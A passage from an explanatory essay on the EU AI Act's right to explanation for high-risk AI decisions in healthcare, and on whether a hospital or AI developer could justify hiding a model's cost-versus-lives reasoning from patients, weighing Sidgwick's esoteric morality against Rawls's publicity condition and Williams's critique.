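The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Someone who believes that a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output has harmed their health, safety or basic rights can ask the organisation that used the system for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage and public authorities' decisions about who qualifies for healthcare services. For private health insurance, it lists risk assessment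 and pricing but not claims handling, so software that rejects a claim for a drug may fall outside the list.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the main rules for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. Patients will probably get little practical benefit from the right before then.

Neither law entitles Ana to read the model's written-out reasoning. Both put the duty to explain on the organisation that makes the decision, which would usually be the hospital, not the model's developer. A hospital that never receives the raw reasoning would have to rely on its own rules, a summary, or an explanation the model writes afterwards, which is a less reliable guide to the model's choice.

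Still, if the price was a main reason for refusing Ana's drug, the hospital could hardly explain the main elements of the decision to her without mentioning the price. The AI Act could therefore make some taboo trade-offs visible even if developers don't change what their models show.

### Could it be right to hide the weighing?

Some philosophers think secrecy could be right when a hospital's AI saves more people by comparing costs and patients would force the hospital to stop if they could read the comparisons.

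In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that an act can be right in secret even if it would be wrong in public, a view philosophers call esoteric morality. Publicity changes an act's consequences, for example by encouraging others to copy an exception they will handle badly. Sidgwick thought this doctrine could itself do harm if everybody believed it, and that its supporters should therefore keep it fairly quiet too.

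Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010) that if only consequences determine what is right, secrecy can sometimes make an act right by changing its consequences. They think this also explains why people may reasonably disapprove of some acts that consequentialism permits. On this view, public anger at pricing lives could be useful in general even if it were mistaken about Ana's hospital.

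Whether this argument justifies hiding the comparisons depends on what would happen if the hospital were honest. Spending the money on nurses instead of Ana's drug would save 2.2 more lives on average (3 − 0.8). If the hospital makes ten such decisions a year, comparing costs saves 22 more lives a year. Suppose exposing the secret would cause 220 deaths, because patients would stop trusting the hospital and avoid treatment.

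If honesty would certainly end the policy:
22 ÷ 220 = 10%

If the policy has a 50% chance of surviving honesty:
11 ÷ 220 = 5%

Secrecy saves more lives only if the yearly chance of exposure is below these figures. British doctors hid dialysis rationing for about two decades, which suggests a yearly chance of around 5%, although one case is a poor basis for an estimate. A secret built into software might not last as long, because testers can give it the same case with different prices. The assumption that the public would reject an honest policy is also doubtful, since NICE has published its threshold for more than 20 years.

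In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls required people choosing principles of justice to assume that everybody would know the principles. A principle that works only while people are unaware of it fails this publicity condition, however much good the secrecy would do.

Rawls applied his publicity condition to the basic institutions of a society, but it is also a useful test of a developer's motives. A company can announce that it hides reasoning to stop rivals from copying it, or to monitor its models better, and the policy will still work. But if the company hides reasoning so that patients won't discover what price it puts on their lives, announcing that purpose would defeat the policy by revealing that it sets such a price.

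A defender of Sidgwick could reply that Rawls assumes morality must be public, and that if openness leads to 22 more deaths a year, somebody has to explain to those patients' families why the principle was worth it. A follower of Rawls could answer that the hospital doesn't know openness would cause those deaths, because it never gave the public a chance to accept the policy.

The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to the relationship that such secrecy creates, in which a small elite acts on reasons that it keeps from the people it rules. He called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he described the hope that a society's ethical institutions would not depend on its members misunderstanding how they work.

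Williams's criticism applies more strongly to an AI developer than to a doctor who makes one secret exception. If the same model advises thousands of hospitals, its developer influences policy for millions of patients who can't see that policy or vote on it. The developer also profits from avoiding a scandal, so outsiders have good reason to distrust its estimate of how many lives secrecy saves.

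An organization can be open about a policy without publishing all of its reasoning. Ana's hospital could publish its maximum price, let an independent body check that the software follows it, and keep the model's reasoning about her in her medical file. She could read that reasoning if she wanted to, and other patients would know the rule before they fell ill.
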